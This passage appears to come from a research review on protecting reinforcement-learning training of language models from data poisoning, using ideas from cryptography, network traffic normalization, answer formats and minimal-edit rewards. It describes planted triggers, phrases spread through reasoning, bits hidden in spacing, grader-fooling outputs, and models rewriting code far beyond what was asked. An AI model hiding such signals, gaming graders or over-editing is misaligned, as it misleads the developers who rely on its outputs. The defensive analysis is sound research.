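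Removing randomness also has drawbacks. Without it, encrypting the same message twice would normally give the same ciphertext and reveal the repetition. Unique-ciphertext schemes prevent this by including a counter, which sender and receiver must keep synchronized. Ateniese and colleagues consider this need to keep state a serious obstacle to deployment, and note that unique signatures don't require state.

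Preuß Mattsson (2022), in *Deterministic ECDSA and EdDSA Signatures with Additional Randomness*, warns that deterministic signing may be vulnerable to a different kind of attacker, one who measures a device or disturbs its calculation. For instance, the attacker can have the device sign the same message twice and compare a normal run with a disturbed one. The draft recommends adding some randomness back to protect the device, which gives up part of the protection against a replaced program.

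### A replacement that waits for a rare input

In 2015 other cryptographers described a way around the first condition, using a replacement program that contains a secret 128-bit string. If the message equals that string, the program attaches the user's key to the ciphertext. On every other message it behaves exactly like the program it replaces.

A user who tests the program on q messages finds the secret string with a probability of at most q/2^128, which is about 1 in 3 × 10^29 for a billion tests. The attacker, who knows the string, only has to get it encrypted once. The attack works against any practical encryption scheme, including those with unique ciphertexts, because the proof assumes that every ciphertext decrypts correctly, and this program violates that assumption on one input. The secret could also be a username, a location or a network address, which an attacker may find easier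 to influence than the message.

The same cryptographers proposed examining recorded traffic instead of testing the program in advance. A detector with the user's key and the recorded messages can check each ciphertext against the genuine algorithm. If ciphertexts are unique, any deviation is visible, so the detector can tell the altered program from the genuine one at least as well as the attacker can. In this approach, unique ciphertexts make a leak detectable afterwards rather than preventing it.

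Ateniese and colleagues found a similar limit for signatures. If a replaced program may fail on a tiny fraction of messages, they can still prove security against an attacker who sees only signatures on random messages, but not against one who chooses what gets signed.

These programs closely resemble language models with a planted trigger, such as those Guo and colleagues produced by poisoning prompts, because ordinary tests of either are unlikely to include the input that sets off the harm.

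The most serious of three important differences, however, is that the detector for encryption has a genuine algorithm to compare against, whereas a developer with a poisoned model usually has no clean copy that would give the right answer to every prompt. Running the poisoned model again reproduces the harmful output.

The second difference favours the developer. A program can test for an exact 128-bit string, but a model has to learn its trigger from training examples. The trigger may therefore be visible in the data, and the model may respond to similar phrases, which would make the trigger easier to find.

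The third difference is that a replaced encryption program does damage by adding information to an otherwise correct ciphertext, while a poisoned model can do damage with the content of its answer, for example by recommending an unsafe setting in canonical form. Requiring a unique output would prevent this only if that output were also right.

### A sanitizer that must stop after one failure

Ateniese and colleagues also studied a reverse firewall, a separate program that sits between the signer and the outside world. It checks each signature and replaces it with a random valid signature for the same message. This removes the signer's influence without requiring a single canonical form. It works for schemes in which anyone can turn one valid signature into another using only public information.

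If the firewall receives an invalid signature, it must shut down permanently. Ateniese and colleagues proved that no firewall can preserve both normal operation and security without this rule. If the firewall instead blocked invalid signatures and kept running, a subverted signer could send a valid signature for each 1 in the secret key and an invalid one for each 0. An observer could then read the key from which signatures were missing.

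The same applies to a training pipeline that rejects non-canonical completions. A contributor can choose which completions fail, and could use that choice to send a message to anyone who sees the record of rejections.

### Normalizing network traffic

Postal censors once removed hidden signals by moving the hands of watches in shipments and rewording telegrams. When one twentieth-century censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the recipient wired back to ask whether father was dead or deceased.

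Mark Handley, Vern Paxson and Christian Kreibich applied the idea to computer networks in 2001. Many organizations use a monitor to check incoming traffic for attacks, but the monitor and the target computer may interpret the same packets differently. For example, an attacker can send two overlapping pieces of a message with different contents. If the monitor keeps the first piece and the target keeps the second, the monitor checks harmless text while the target receives a harmful command.

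A traffic normalizer rewrites packets before they reach the monitor or the target, so that only one reading remains. To handle overlapping pieces, it keeps a copy of data that the target has not yet acknowledged and makes later copies agree with the first. If only the monitor received the cleaned traffic, the target could still interpret the original packets differently. Similarly, normalizing a completion only for the grader leaves the trainer with the raw text.

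Some rewriting breaks functions that people rely on. Every packet carries a number that each router lowers by one, and a router discards the packet when the number reaches zero. An attacker can set this number so that a decoy packet reaches the monitor but expires before the target. A normalizer can prevent this by raising low values. But traceroute, a standard tool for finding network faults, sends packets that expire at successive routers, so it no longer shows the routers behind the normalizer. Raising the number also makes it less effective at its original purpose of stopping packets from circulating forever.

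The "don't fragment" flag tells routers to discard an oversized packet and notify the sender instead of splitting it. Attackers can use it to send packets that reach the monitor but not the target. If the normalizer clears the flag, these packets arrive in pieces, but honest senders no longer learn the largest packet size that the route can carry. Developers who strip "redundant" parts of a model's output also risk losing something useful. Code comments don't affect unit tests, for example, but people who maintain the program may need them.

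Attackers can also target the normalizer. It has to keep a record of open connections, so they can try to exhaust its memory. After a restart, it has no record of how existing connections began, so it must either guess their state or cut them off.

In 2002 Gina Fisk and colleagues coined the term "minimal requisite fidelity" for the degree of faithfulness to the original that users still find acceptable but that destroys hidden communication. For a photograph, the limit depends on human perception, and a little random noise may be enough to erase a message. For a packet header, the limit has to come from the protocol's specification, because noise could break the connection. For example, the header field that marks the position of urgent data has no meaning unless a separate flag is on. A normalizer can therefore set the field to zero whenever the flag is off, without affecting any correctly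 written program.

This distinction suggests that narrowing will work better for the code in a completion than for the reasoning text before an answer. A program's syntax has a specification, and changes such as consistent renaming of local variables usually preserve what the program does. Reasoning text has no specification, so a developer who rewrites it must judge which differences matter, as the censor did.

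### One acceptable completion per seed

The closest counterpart to unique ciphertexts for language models is bitwise reproducible generation, in which a second computer can regenerate a completion bit for bit. Models normally choose each token at random according to its probability, but a starting value, the seed, determines the sequence of random numbers used for these choices. With the same model, prompt, settings and seed, and with identical arithmetic, only one completion is possible.

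Blagoev and colleagues argue, without having tested it, that this would let participants in decentralised training verify each other's completions perfectly. It would close the gap that let the false sum pass their probability check. Suppose that, after "2+2=", the model gives "4" a probability of 97% and "5" a probability of 1%. The probability check accepts both. With a public seed, the random number for that position might select "4", in which case a completion with "5" would fail.

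Like the counter in unique-ciphertext encryption, the seed allows variety without giving the sender a choice. GRPO needs this variety because the model would learn nothing from a group of identical completions. Twelve different seeds can give twelve different completions, and others can check each one.

This works only if contributors cannot choose their seeds. In the attack with overlong reasoning, the attacker sampled 80 completions per question and submitted the longest of those with the highest reward. If contributors only had to publish their seeds, the attacker could try 80 seeds, publish the one that gave the longest text, and pass the check. The training system would have to assign seeds in advance, and contributors would have to submit every assigned completion, including the unsuccessful ones. An attacker who picks the prompts would still have some choice, even if every completion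 were reproducible. Blagoev and colleagues say that the method "can be the perfect defense", which seems true only if the seeds, the prompts and the set of submitted completions are also fixed.

Identical arithmetic is hard to achieve because computers round intermediate results, so the order of operations can change the answer. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 100,000,000 and −100,000,000 and then 1 gives 1. If the computer adds −100,000,000 and 1 first, rounding loses the 1 and the total is 0. Different graphics processors add long lists of numbers in different orders. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but one can occasionally change which token the random number selects, and every later token may then differ.

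Blagoev and colleagues point to *Verde*, a 2025 system by Arasu Arun and colleagues, as a solution. Its library of reproducible operations fixes the order of the arithmetic on all supported hardware. *Verde* was designed for clients who pay others to run machine-learning programs. The client gives the same job to several providers, and if their results differ, a referee finds the first step where they disagree and checks it. The client gets the correct result as long as at least one provider is honest. Without reproducible arithmetic, two honest providers could get different results because of rounding alone.

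Participants in decentralised GRPO would also need identical models throughout training. If each participant updates its own copy, the updates must be reproducible too, because a small difference in the weights could make honest completions fail the check.

Like the probability check, the method fails when participants deliberately train different models. A receiver would need a current copy of every other participant's model, which Blagoev and colleagues consider infeasible. Even if the receiver had those copies, an attacker could first train its own model to write the planted phrase and then generate completions honestly from it. Every token would match the seed even though the completions contained the phrase.

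## What does a required answer format block, and what does it cost?

A required answer format restricts a model less than reproducible generation does. It leaves the reasoning unrestricted and fixes only the form of the final answer, so that a simple program can compare it with the reference. Developers adopted such formats to make grading accurate and to let other software read a model's output. Most of the evidence comes from tests with no attacker, so what this section says about poisoning is inferred, except where it refers to the decentralised experiments of Blagoev and colleagues.

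### How a problem gets a single right answer

In mathematics, the prompt usually tells the model to put its final answer inside a LaTeX command, \boxed{}, and the grader reads only what is in the box. An answer that the grader cannot parse normally counts as wrong, as it does in the tests in *LoGRA* (2026). This format specifies where the answer goes but not how to write it, so the model can give the same value as 1/2, 0.5 or 50%.

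Requiring integer answers also fixes how an answer is written. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a training set of about 17,000 maths problems from the web and competition sites. The original answers included expressions and formulas, which are hard to parse by rule, so they selected or rewrote problems to make every answer an integer, as in the AIME, an American competition whose answers run from 0 to 999.

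A language model did the rewriting. It identified the form of the original answer, reworded the problem, solved the new version and gave an integer. In the published example, the problem asks for the smallest x that satisfies

x² + y² − 22x − 16y + 113 = 0

and the listed answer is 11 − 2√6. The reworded problem explains that the answer has the form k − m√n and asks for k + m + n, which is 11 + 2 + 6 = 19.

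The listed answer is wrong. Completing the squares gives (x − 11)² + (y − 8)² = 72, so the smallest x is 11 − √72, or 11 − 6√2. The integer is still right, because 11 + 6 + 2 is also 19. A grader that checks only the integer cannot distinguish the two expressions, so a model that derives the wrong one gets full reward.

The conversion can also turn equal answers into different ones. The number 11 − 6√2 can be written as 11 − 3√8 or 11 − √72, which would give 22 and 84 instead of 19. The reworded problem does not specify which form to use, so a model that chose an unusual one would lose its reward despite solving the original problem.

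A multiple-choice answer needs only a letter. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that a program could reliably extract that letter from every output format tested, but could not do the same for open-ended maths answers.

JSON is a notation that stores data in named fields, and a schema lists the fields and what each may contain. Constrained decoding can enforce a schema. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) used a typical one, with a "reason" field that may hold any text and an "answer" field that must hold an integer within a given range.

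### What the format closes

If the grader rewards only one integer, written in its plain form, every successful completion has the same answer field. This is the case N = 1 in the formal model, so an attacker cannot hide anything in that field. If the correct answer were 19 and the grader also accepted 019, +19 and 19.0, the attacker could choose among four variants, which is enough to encode two bits.

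A narrow answer field can also protect against graders that reward particular words. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grader errors. In one, Egashira and colleagues altered a grader for arithmetic tasks so that it wrongly accepted responses with a certain feature. When the feature was the word "python", the model's true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. When it was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Neither word could have affected the reward if the developer had passed only the extracted integer to the grader, though Egashira and colleagues did not test this defence.

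Integer answers also remove the need for a language model as grader. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the maths answers that rule-based graders accept are correct. In one test on a common maths benchmark, a language-model grader produced 33.6% false positives (wrong answers it accepted). Other models gave full marks to responses containing only a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase.

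Even for integers, one grader in the survey accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger, probably because it allows a small relative error. An attacker could then choose among the right answer and its neighbours.

### What the format leaves open

A required answer format does not restrict the reasoning before the answer. Yu and colleagues allowed up to 20,480 tokens per completion, which could carry about 350,000 bits at the maximum of 17 bits per unchecked token, although ordinary text would carry far less. The decentralised experiments are direct evidence that attackers can use this space, since both the planted phrase and the false sum spread through the reasoning field.

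A schema can leave the reasoning inside it almost unrestricted. The XML rules that Lee and colleagues used allow any text without angle brackets in the reasoning field, so an irrelevant phrase or "2 + 2 = 5" would pass. They also allow any number of spaces, tabs and line breaks between fields. Someone could hide four bits in a valid output by varying a single gap from 0 to 15 spaces. A developer can prevent this by writing rules that require exact spacing.

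A length limit is one format rule that does apply to reasoning. Yu and colleagues do not penalize completions of up to 16,384 tokens, then increase the penalty linearly to a full point at 20,480. They added this penalty to improve training, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 38% to 41%. It would also discourage an attacker's overlong reasoning, but only above 16,384 tokens. Reasoning for a school-level problem that needs 300 tokens could grow fiftyfold without any penalty.

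Banning particular words is also unlikely to keep harmful messages out of the reasoning field, because a model that had learned such a message could probably express it in other words. Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to label film reviews as positive or negative, then blocked both labels and allowed only words such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Although the models received no instructions about the substitutes, they still classified 76.0% to 85.8% of the reviews correctly, down from 81.6% to 94.6% without the ban.

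### Tasks that do not fit the format

A mathematical proof has no final value to compare with a reference, and many proofs of the same theorem can be equally good. Essays and open-ended advice have the same problem. If a question has several answers, they can be combined into one number, such as their sum, but this loses information. The solutions 3, 5 and 7 add up to 15, and so do 1, 5 and 9.

A developer who selects problems that already have the required answer format, instead of rewriting the others, may discard much of a dataset. *ReDiPPO* (2026) keeps only the 40,188 integer-answer problems from the roughly 103,000 in DeepMath-103K, which discards about 61% of them.

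Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *TinyV* that developers often exclude problems whose answers contain ordinary language or complicated formulas, because rule-based graders handle such answers badly. Excluding these problems can affect what a model learns. They found that models trained on easily checked questions performed poorly on questions that were hard to check.

The success of integer-only training doesn't contradict this. With their full method, Yu and colleagues raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from almost 0% to 50%. AIME answers are also integers, so we can't tell from this result whether the model became worse at proofs or at questions with several parts.

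Developers can allow proofs again by asking for them in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. But Lean accepts any valid proof, so the attacker can again choose among many acceptable outputs. Gupta and Joshi add that a Lean proof establishes only the formal statement, which may not match the intended problem. Some statements in existing benchmarks are trivially true because someone translated the problem into Lean badly.

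### Correct answers in the wrong notation

A false negative is a correct answer that the grader rejects. Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens by having a 7-billion-parameter model answer each of more than 250,000 maths problems four times. They collected the 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer but were marked wrong by a widely used rule-based grader. Two larger language models then regraded these responses and agreed that 87,000 of them (38.5%) were correct. The researchers checked 200 of those by hand and disagreed with only one.

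The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, though the abstract mistakenly describes it as a share of all the model's responses. The model wrote about a million responses, so the wrongly rejected ones made up roughly 9% of the total. This fits the survey by Gupta and Joshi, in which rule-based graders recognize 86% to 93% of correct maths answers on average. For general science questions, the figure is only 35% to 58%.

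The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference. Formatting differences, such as a missing space, came second, and differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality, came third. Small differences in a grader's settings can also greatly change how many correct answers it accepts. In another study from the survey, four configurations of popular maths graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference.

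False negatives also slow training. Xu and colleagues ran GRPO on 5,000 difficult problems with eight completions per prompt, and the grader wrongly rejected about 20% of completions on average. Early in training, the grader found no correct completion for 50% of prompts, while the language-model judges found none for 35%. The 15% of prompts that make up the difference had correct completions but gave no training signal, because every completion in the group received zero reward.

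The researchers then trained a small language model to recheck rejected answers, which raised pass rates by up to 10% on their benchmarks. This brings back a grader that reads free text, and Gupta and Joshi report that models have learned to fool specially trained graders of this kind. Integer answers avoid most of the notation problems without such a grader. A developer therefore has to choose between excluding some tasks, rejecting some correct answers and using a grader that is easier to fool.

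### How likely is a lucky guess?

A small set of possible answers makes both grading and guessing easy. With four options, a random guess succeeds 25% of the time. If a model guesses in all sixteen completions of a group, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.75^16, or 99%, and about four completions will be right. With 1,000 equally likely integers, a guess succeeds 0.1% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in the group falls to 1.6%. Real answers are not equally likely, so a model that has learned which integers are common will do somewhat better.

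A formula in the survey puts lucky guesses and false negatives on the same scale. Let ρ⁺ be the chance that the grader rewards a completion it should not, and ρ⁻ the chance that it rejects one it should reward. If these errors are random, the average difference in reward between good and bad completions shrinks from 1 to

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

Suppose the developer wants to reward only completions that solve the problem, and a model that fails to solve it guesses at random. Multiple choice with four options then gives J = 0.75, and an integer answer with 1,000 possible values gives J = 0.999. One study of maths answers in free notation measured 10.4% false negatives and no false positives for a rule-based grader, which gives J = 0.896. The language-model grader with 33.6% false positives also had 16.2% false negatives, which gives J = 0.502. By this rough measure, integers preserve the training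 signal best, and multiple choice does worse than free notation with a rule-based grader.

Guessing helps an attacker only on questions where honest models do worse than chance. The planted text spreads only if completions that contain it succeed more often than the others in the group. An attacker who cannot solve a four-option question can submit one completion for each letter, but will not know which is right. If all four contain the planted phrase, they succeed 25% of the time. Honest models that do better than chance will outperform them, and training will make the phrase less likely. Weak models can do worse than chance, as one with 3 billion parameters did when it scored 22.9% on the four-option science questions of Lee and colleagues.

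### Does a required format make reasoning worse?

Lee and colleagues define the format tax as a model's performance when it can answer freely minus its performance when it must use a required format. They tested six open-weight models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and four closed models on competition maths, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and writing. The required formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX.

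Across the three reasoning tasks, the open-weight models averaged 61.5% accuracy with free-form answers. Accuracy fell to 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and to 55.7% when constrained decoding also enforced it. All six models lost accuracy on average. Of 144 comparisons, 72 showed a statistically significant loss and four showed a significant gain.

The closed models did better. GPT-5 nano, the oldest of them, lost 5.2 points on average without constrained decoding. The three newer ones, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, gained between 1.2 and 2.5 points. Constrained decoding caused a severe problem in only one of the three, GPT-5.4 nano. Its accuracy fell by 59 points when it had to answer maths problems in XML, because it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation. It didn't have this problem with JSON, probably because its developers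 had trained it on that format.

To find the source of the loss, Lee and colleagues used the same prompt with and without constrained decoding. In the open-weight models, the prompt alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Of 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 already showed it with the prompt alone. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy did not improve.

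One likely reason is that a required format changes how much a model writes. About 71% of the formatted responses were shorter than the free-form ones, and the median difference across all pairs was 162 tokens. When the format shortened or lengthened the response most, more than 40% of previously correct answers became wrong. Shorter reasoning gives an attacker less text to exploit, but in these tests it often made the model less accurate.

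Some of the measured loss was due to grading errors. The researchers first graded the maths problems with a rule-based grader and measured an average loss of 10.1 points, but the grader had rejected correct answers such as "10%" where the reference was 10. After they replaced it with a language model, the loss fell to 6.6 points. The rule-based grader had missed correct answers in 3.3% of free responses and 10.5% of Markdown responses. During training, such a grader would also reward the model for avoiding Markdown.

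### When blocking tokens raises accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues argue that blocking tokens does no harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. Suppose the model has finished its reasoning and the right answer consists of the tokens s_1 to s_T. Without constrained decoding, the probability of writing it is

P = p(s_1) × p(s_2) × … × p(s_T)

where each factor is the probability of a token given everything before it. At step t, constrained decoding sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and divides the others by Z_t, the total probability of the permitted tokens. Each factor p(s_t) therefore becomes p(s_t)/Z_t, and the accuracy becomes

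P / Z, where Z = Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T

Since no Z_t is greater than 1, accuracy cannot fall. It rises if the rule blocks any token the model might have chosen on the way to the right answer.

For example, suppose the right answer is 28, and the model starts its answer with "28" 60% of the time, another whole number 20% of the time, and a non-number 20% of the time. After any whole number, it stops 90% of the time and otherwise adds ".00". If the grader accepts only "28", the accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. The probability that the whole answer is a whole number is Z = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so a rule that allows only whole numbers raises the accuracy to 0.54/0.72 = 75%.

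The argument assumes that the right answer satisfies the rule. If the right answer breaks the rule, accuracy is zero. This can happen by accident. Many models wrap JSON in a Markdown code block, and if the grader accepts the wrapper but the rule blocks it, constrained decoding removes answers that would have counted as correct. The argument also assumes the reasoning stays the same, so it does not cover rules that apply while the model is still reasoning.

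Permitted wrong answers also become more likely. In the example, the probability that the answer begins with one of the other whole numbers rises from 20% to 25%. If a poisoned model tends to give a particular wrong integer, constrained decoding makes that integer more likely too.

Nguyen and colleagues tested ten models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters and measured separately how each kind of rule changed scores. Rules restricting which answers are possible, rather than their layout, raised scores by as much as 17.4 points. The largest gain came from a task in which the model joins the last letters of four names. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that reasoned freely and then answered in JSON scored 53.6%. Enforcing valid JSON left this unchanged, but requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%. In one typical correction, a model listed the letters o, y, a and a in its reasoning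 but answered "oya". With the rule, it answered "oyaa".

On school-level maths, constrained decoding mostly added between 2 and 5 points for models that already followed the format well. Larger gains often reflect strict grading. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had to reason inside JSON rose from 0% to 86.7% with constrained decoding. Without it, the grader could read only 0.2% of the model's outputs, so the 0% is a poor measure of its ability to solve the problems.

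Like Lee and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues trace most of the damage to asking the model to reason in an unfamiliar format. The two teams disagree about the small additional effect of blocking tokens, which Lee and colleagues measured as a loss of 1.6 points and Nguyen and colleagues mostly as a gain. Nguyen and colleagues saw the most consistent gains from rules that contained information about the answer, such as its length, while Lee and colleagues enforced only the layout. Their grading also differed. Lee and colleagues gave credit for correct answers in invalid outputs, so constrained decoding could not raise scores by making answers readable.

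### Reasoning first, format later

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, uses the term "premature serialization" for the problem of a model having to produce formatted output before it has finished reasoning. Fan tested four closed models with JSON schemas of increasing complexity. The table shows their accuracy on 100 hard competition problems.

| Required output | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
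|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning and answer | 92.3% | 86.0% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
| JSON with an answer field only | 91.7% | 89.7% | 17.0% | 53.7% |
| JSON with one free reasoning field | 95.7% | 90.3% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
| JSON with structured steps | 93.7% | 86.0% | 54.3% | 47.1% |
| JSON with a long, nested schema | 93.0% | 55.3% | 42.3% | 36.3% |

Adding a single free-form reasoning field barely reduced accuracy. The long schema, with fields for the known values, the approach and a verification of each step, severely reduced the accuracy of three models. The length of the instructions explains only part of this drop. In one set of tests, Haiku scored 80.7% when Fan asked for the same information in ordinary prose, but 52.5% with the long JSON schema.

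The answer-only schema comes closest to blocking written reasoning, and GPT-4o's accuracy collapsed under it. The other models lost little or no accuracy, possibly because they reasoned before writing the JSON. They could do so because the experiment used instructions without constrained decoding. A stricter test forced GPT-4o mini to submit its answer through a function call, a structured message to another program. The model usually wrote no reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%.

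Much of the difference between Haiku's large loss in Fan's tests and Lee and colleagues' finding that the same model showed no format tax comes from the length limit. Fan initially allowed 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON responses hit that limit. With 8,192 tokens, the limit Lee and colleagues used, the loss shrank from 36.2 to 4.7 points. GPT-4o mini never hit the limit and still lost 28 points, so running out of space is not the only cause. Fan suggests that formatting and reasoning compete for a model's limited capacity, which would also explain why easy problems showed little effect.

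A required format may also lower stronger models' accuracy somewhat. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96.2% of 133 AIME problems without a required format and 91.0% in JSON, but a difference of seven problems could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Sonnet had seemed unaffected, but when Fan later repeated the test with the long schema, it scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%. Fan attributes this to changes in the provider's service, but the cause remains uncertain.

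Both studies found that models generally did better when they answered freely first and formatted the answer afterwards. Fan told models to reason freely and then convert their solution to JSON, which recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o mini's. Lee and colleagues used two calls, one for a free answer and another to reformat it. This significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two, but used roughly twice as many tokens. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad before its visible answer improved results in 43 comparisons but worsened them in 11.

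None of these studies trained a model to use the format, so it is still unknown how much a required format reduces accuracy during training. Reinforcement learning might shrink the drop in accuracy as a model learns a schema, and the results for newer closed models suggest that the drop can be overcome.

### The remedy reopens the gap

Letting a model reason freely before it gives a formatted answer restores accuracy, because the format no longer interferes with the reasoning. But it also gives an attacker unconstrained text in which to plant a phrase, which a strict format would have prevented. In the scratchpad experiments of Lee and colleagues, the reasoning was about as long before a structured answer as before a free one, and fewer than 3% of sentences in the scratchpad mentioned the format. Training would still reinforce a phrase planted in the scratchpad when the answer was correct.

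Splitting the work into two calls doesn't solve this by itself. Training only on the second call would keep text planted in the first out of the training data, but the model would learn to reformat answers rather than reason its way to them. Training on both calls would expose the model to everything in the free-form first call.

Two calls are more useful for delivering answers, because anything hidden in the reasoning never reaches users or programs that receive only a canonical integer.

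Restricting the reasoning itself would narrow the gap, but the effect on accuracy is hard to predict. Nguyen and colleagues tried a very mild rule that required models to begin with "Let's think step by step". On the 2026 AIME, average accuracy rose from 81.9% to 84.3% for a 27-billion-parameter model but fell from 62.2% to 55.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model. Their proof does not guarantee accuracy here, because a rule on reasoning can exclude some of the paths that lead to the right answer. The rule also fixed only the first few words, so an attacker could still use everything after them.

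## Can models be held to the smallest edit, and what harm still fits in one?

A program rarely has a single right form, so requiring a fixed answer format does little to protect code. In repair tasks, the model starts from a program that almost works, so the developer can instead reward it for changing as little as possible. Extra code then lowers the reward, whether the model added it out of habit or an attacker planted it. The studies of small edits come from software engineering and none included an attacker, so their relevance to poisoning is inferred from how the rewards work.

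### Measuring over-editing

Over-editing means changing more code than a repair requires. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes a function with an off-by-one error that a one-line change would fix. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding code to validate the input, convert data types and handle missing values. Its version and the one-line repair pass the same five tests, so a grader that only runs the tests gives both full reward.

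To measure the difference, Zhu and colleagues use the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into another. They count tokens of the programming language, such as names, operators and brackets, and ignore comments and layout. They then divide by the length of the longer version. If C is the broken program, G the reference repair and M the model's version, the excess edit distance is

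E(M) = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Suppose a function has 50 tokens and the reference repair replaces one of them. The reference distance is 1/50, or 0.02. If a model replaces the same token but also inserts 30 others, its output has 80 tokens and its distance is 31/80, or about 0.39. The excess is the difference between the two distances, about 0.37. An excess of zero means the model's edit is as large as the reference repair, and a negative excess means it is smaller.

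The measure agrees well with human judgement. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs and found the one with the lower excess easier to review in 94.8% of the decided cases. However, a large excess does not always mean the edit was unnecessary. In an audit of 100 repairs with a high excess, 79 contained needless changes, 17 were valid alternative repairs, and 4 were unclear.

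### What frontier models do, and what one sentence changes

Zhu and colleagues built their benchmark from 400 tasks in BigCodeBench, a public collection of Python problems with solutions and tests. They inserted one or two small bugs into each solution, such as a reversed comparison or a shifted index, and kept only programs that then failed the tests. The smallest intended repair is known because it undoes the inserted bugs. The functions average about ten lines. Of the repairs, 50.2% change a single token and 91.8% change at most two.

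Models that repair more programs do not always make larger edits. With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 91.2% of the programs with an average excess of 0.075, while GPT-5.5 repaired 82.3% with an excess of 0.299. Models can also make large rewrites when fixing easy bugs. Among the bug types that most often led to over-editing, errors in slice boundaries (the start and end points of a section of a list) had the highest repair rate, 87.4%, but also the largest excess, 0.353.

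The researchers then added one clause to the request, asking the model to "keep as much of the original code as possible". Across 50 combinations of model and settings, the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the pass rate rose from 81.5% to 83.7%. The excess fell in all 50 combinations, and the pass rate rose in 40.

Other evidence on such instructions is less favourable. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 repair systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects. Successful patches from the median system changed 122% more lines than the developers' patches. The excess was 209% for systems explicitly instructed to keep changes small and 191% for systems with no such instruction. The systems differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the instruction. Repeated revision was more clearly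 associated with patch size. The excess was 406% for systems that revised their patches and 96% for those that did not.

An instruction to make small edits can also make a model less accurate. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, told GPT-4 to make minimal changes when repairing hardware designs written in Verilog. Its pass rate fell from 69.5% to 56.0%, although the share of its repairs that were both correct and no larger than the reference rose from 2.3% to 22.1%. An instruction doesn't enforce small edits, so a model can still learn to add planted code if training rewards it.

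### Rewarding only unit tests

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a repair for passing unit tests, regardless of the size of the edit. Ke and colleagues tracked both correctness and edit cost, which they define as the number of changed lines divided by the number of lines in the broken program. During training on Python and Verilog, correctness improved while edit cost grew, eventually exceeding 0.6.

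The final results show the same problem. This training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's pass rate on Verilog from 57.4% to 68.4%, but the share of its repairs that were both correct and no larger than the reference fell from 36.7% to 8.5%. On Python, the pass rate rose from 86.3% to 89.8%, while that share fell from 60.7% to 47.4%.

In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) found similar growth when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO. As the model's pass rate levelled off, its average edit on the training tasks grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines. It also became more likely to "repair" programs that had no bug. On 200 correct programs, it left 30.8% unchanged at first, but only 20.5% near the end of training.

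Zhan and colleagues' test results are more mixed. On new tasks, their 4-billion-parameter model edited 13.8 lines on average, down from 15.3 before training. But the share of edited lines that the repair needed, which they call precision, fell from 35.8% to 30.0%, and it also fell in the two larger models they trained. The evidence that test-only training makes edits less precise is therefore more consistent than the evidence that it makes them longer.

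The cause is also uncertain. According to the covariance formula for GRPO, an unchecked feature spreads if it correlates with reward. Before training, smaller edits were slightly more likely to pass, with a correlation of 0.13 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.14 for the 9-billion-parameter model, so training should have made edits slightly smaller. The correlation may have changed during training, or updates that taught the model to repair harder programs may also have made it rewrite easy ones.

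Whatever the cause, over-editing helps an attacker. If a model routinely adds dozens of lines that nobody requested, one malicious line among them is unlikely to stand out.

### Imitating small repairs or rewarding them

Zhu and colleagues compared several ways to train a 4-billion-parameter model to make smaller edits. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, the model repaired 93.2% of programs with the types of bug it had seen in training but only 45.8% of those with new types. Its score on a general coding benchmark fell from 32.6% to 17.7%.

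Reinforcement learning generalized much better. The model repaired 80.2% of programs with familiar types of bug and 78.2% with new ones, with an average excess of 0.050 on the new types. Its general coding score rose slightly to 33.2%. For a program that passed the tests, the reward was

r = 0.1 − E(M)

and a program that failed received −0.2. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scored lower than a failed one. When the researchers rewarded only correctness, the excess on new types of bug was 0.189 and the pass rate was 73.5%.

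### Four remedies

**A size penalty** subtracts something from the reward for larger edits. Ke and colleagues call their version edit-aware GRPO, or EA-GRPO. It applies the penalty only if a large enough share of the completions in a group pass the tests, 80% in their best run. For each correct completion, the reward is then

R = 1 − β × σ((D − mean) / std)

D is the edit cost, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the correct completions in the group. σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Incorrect completions receive zero.

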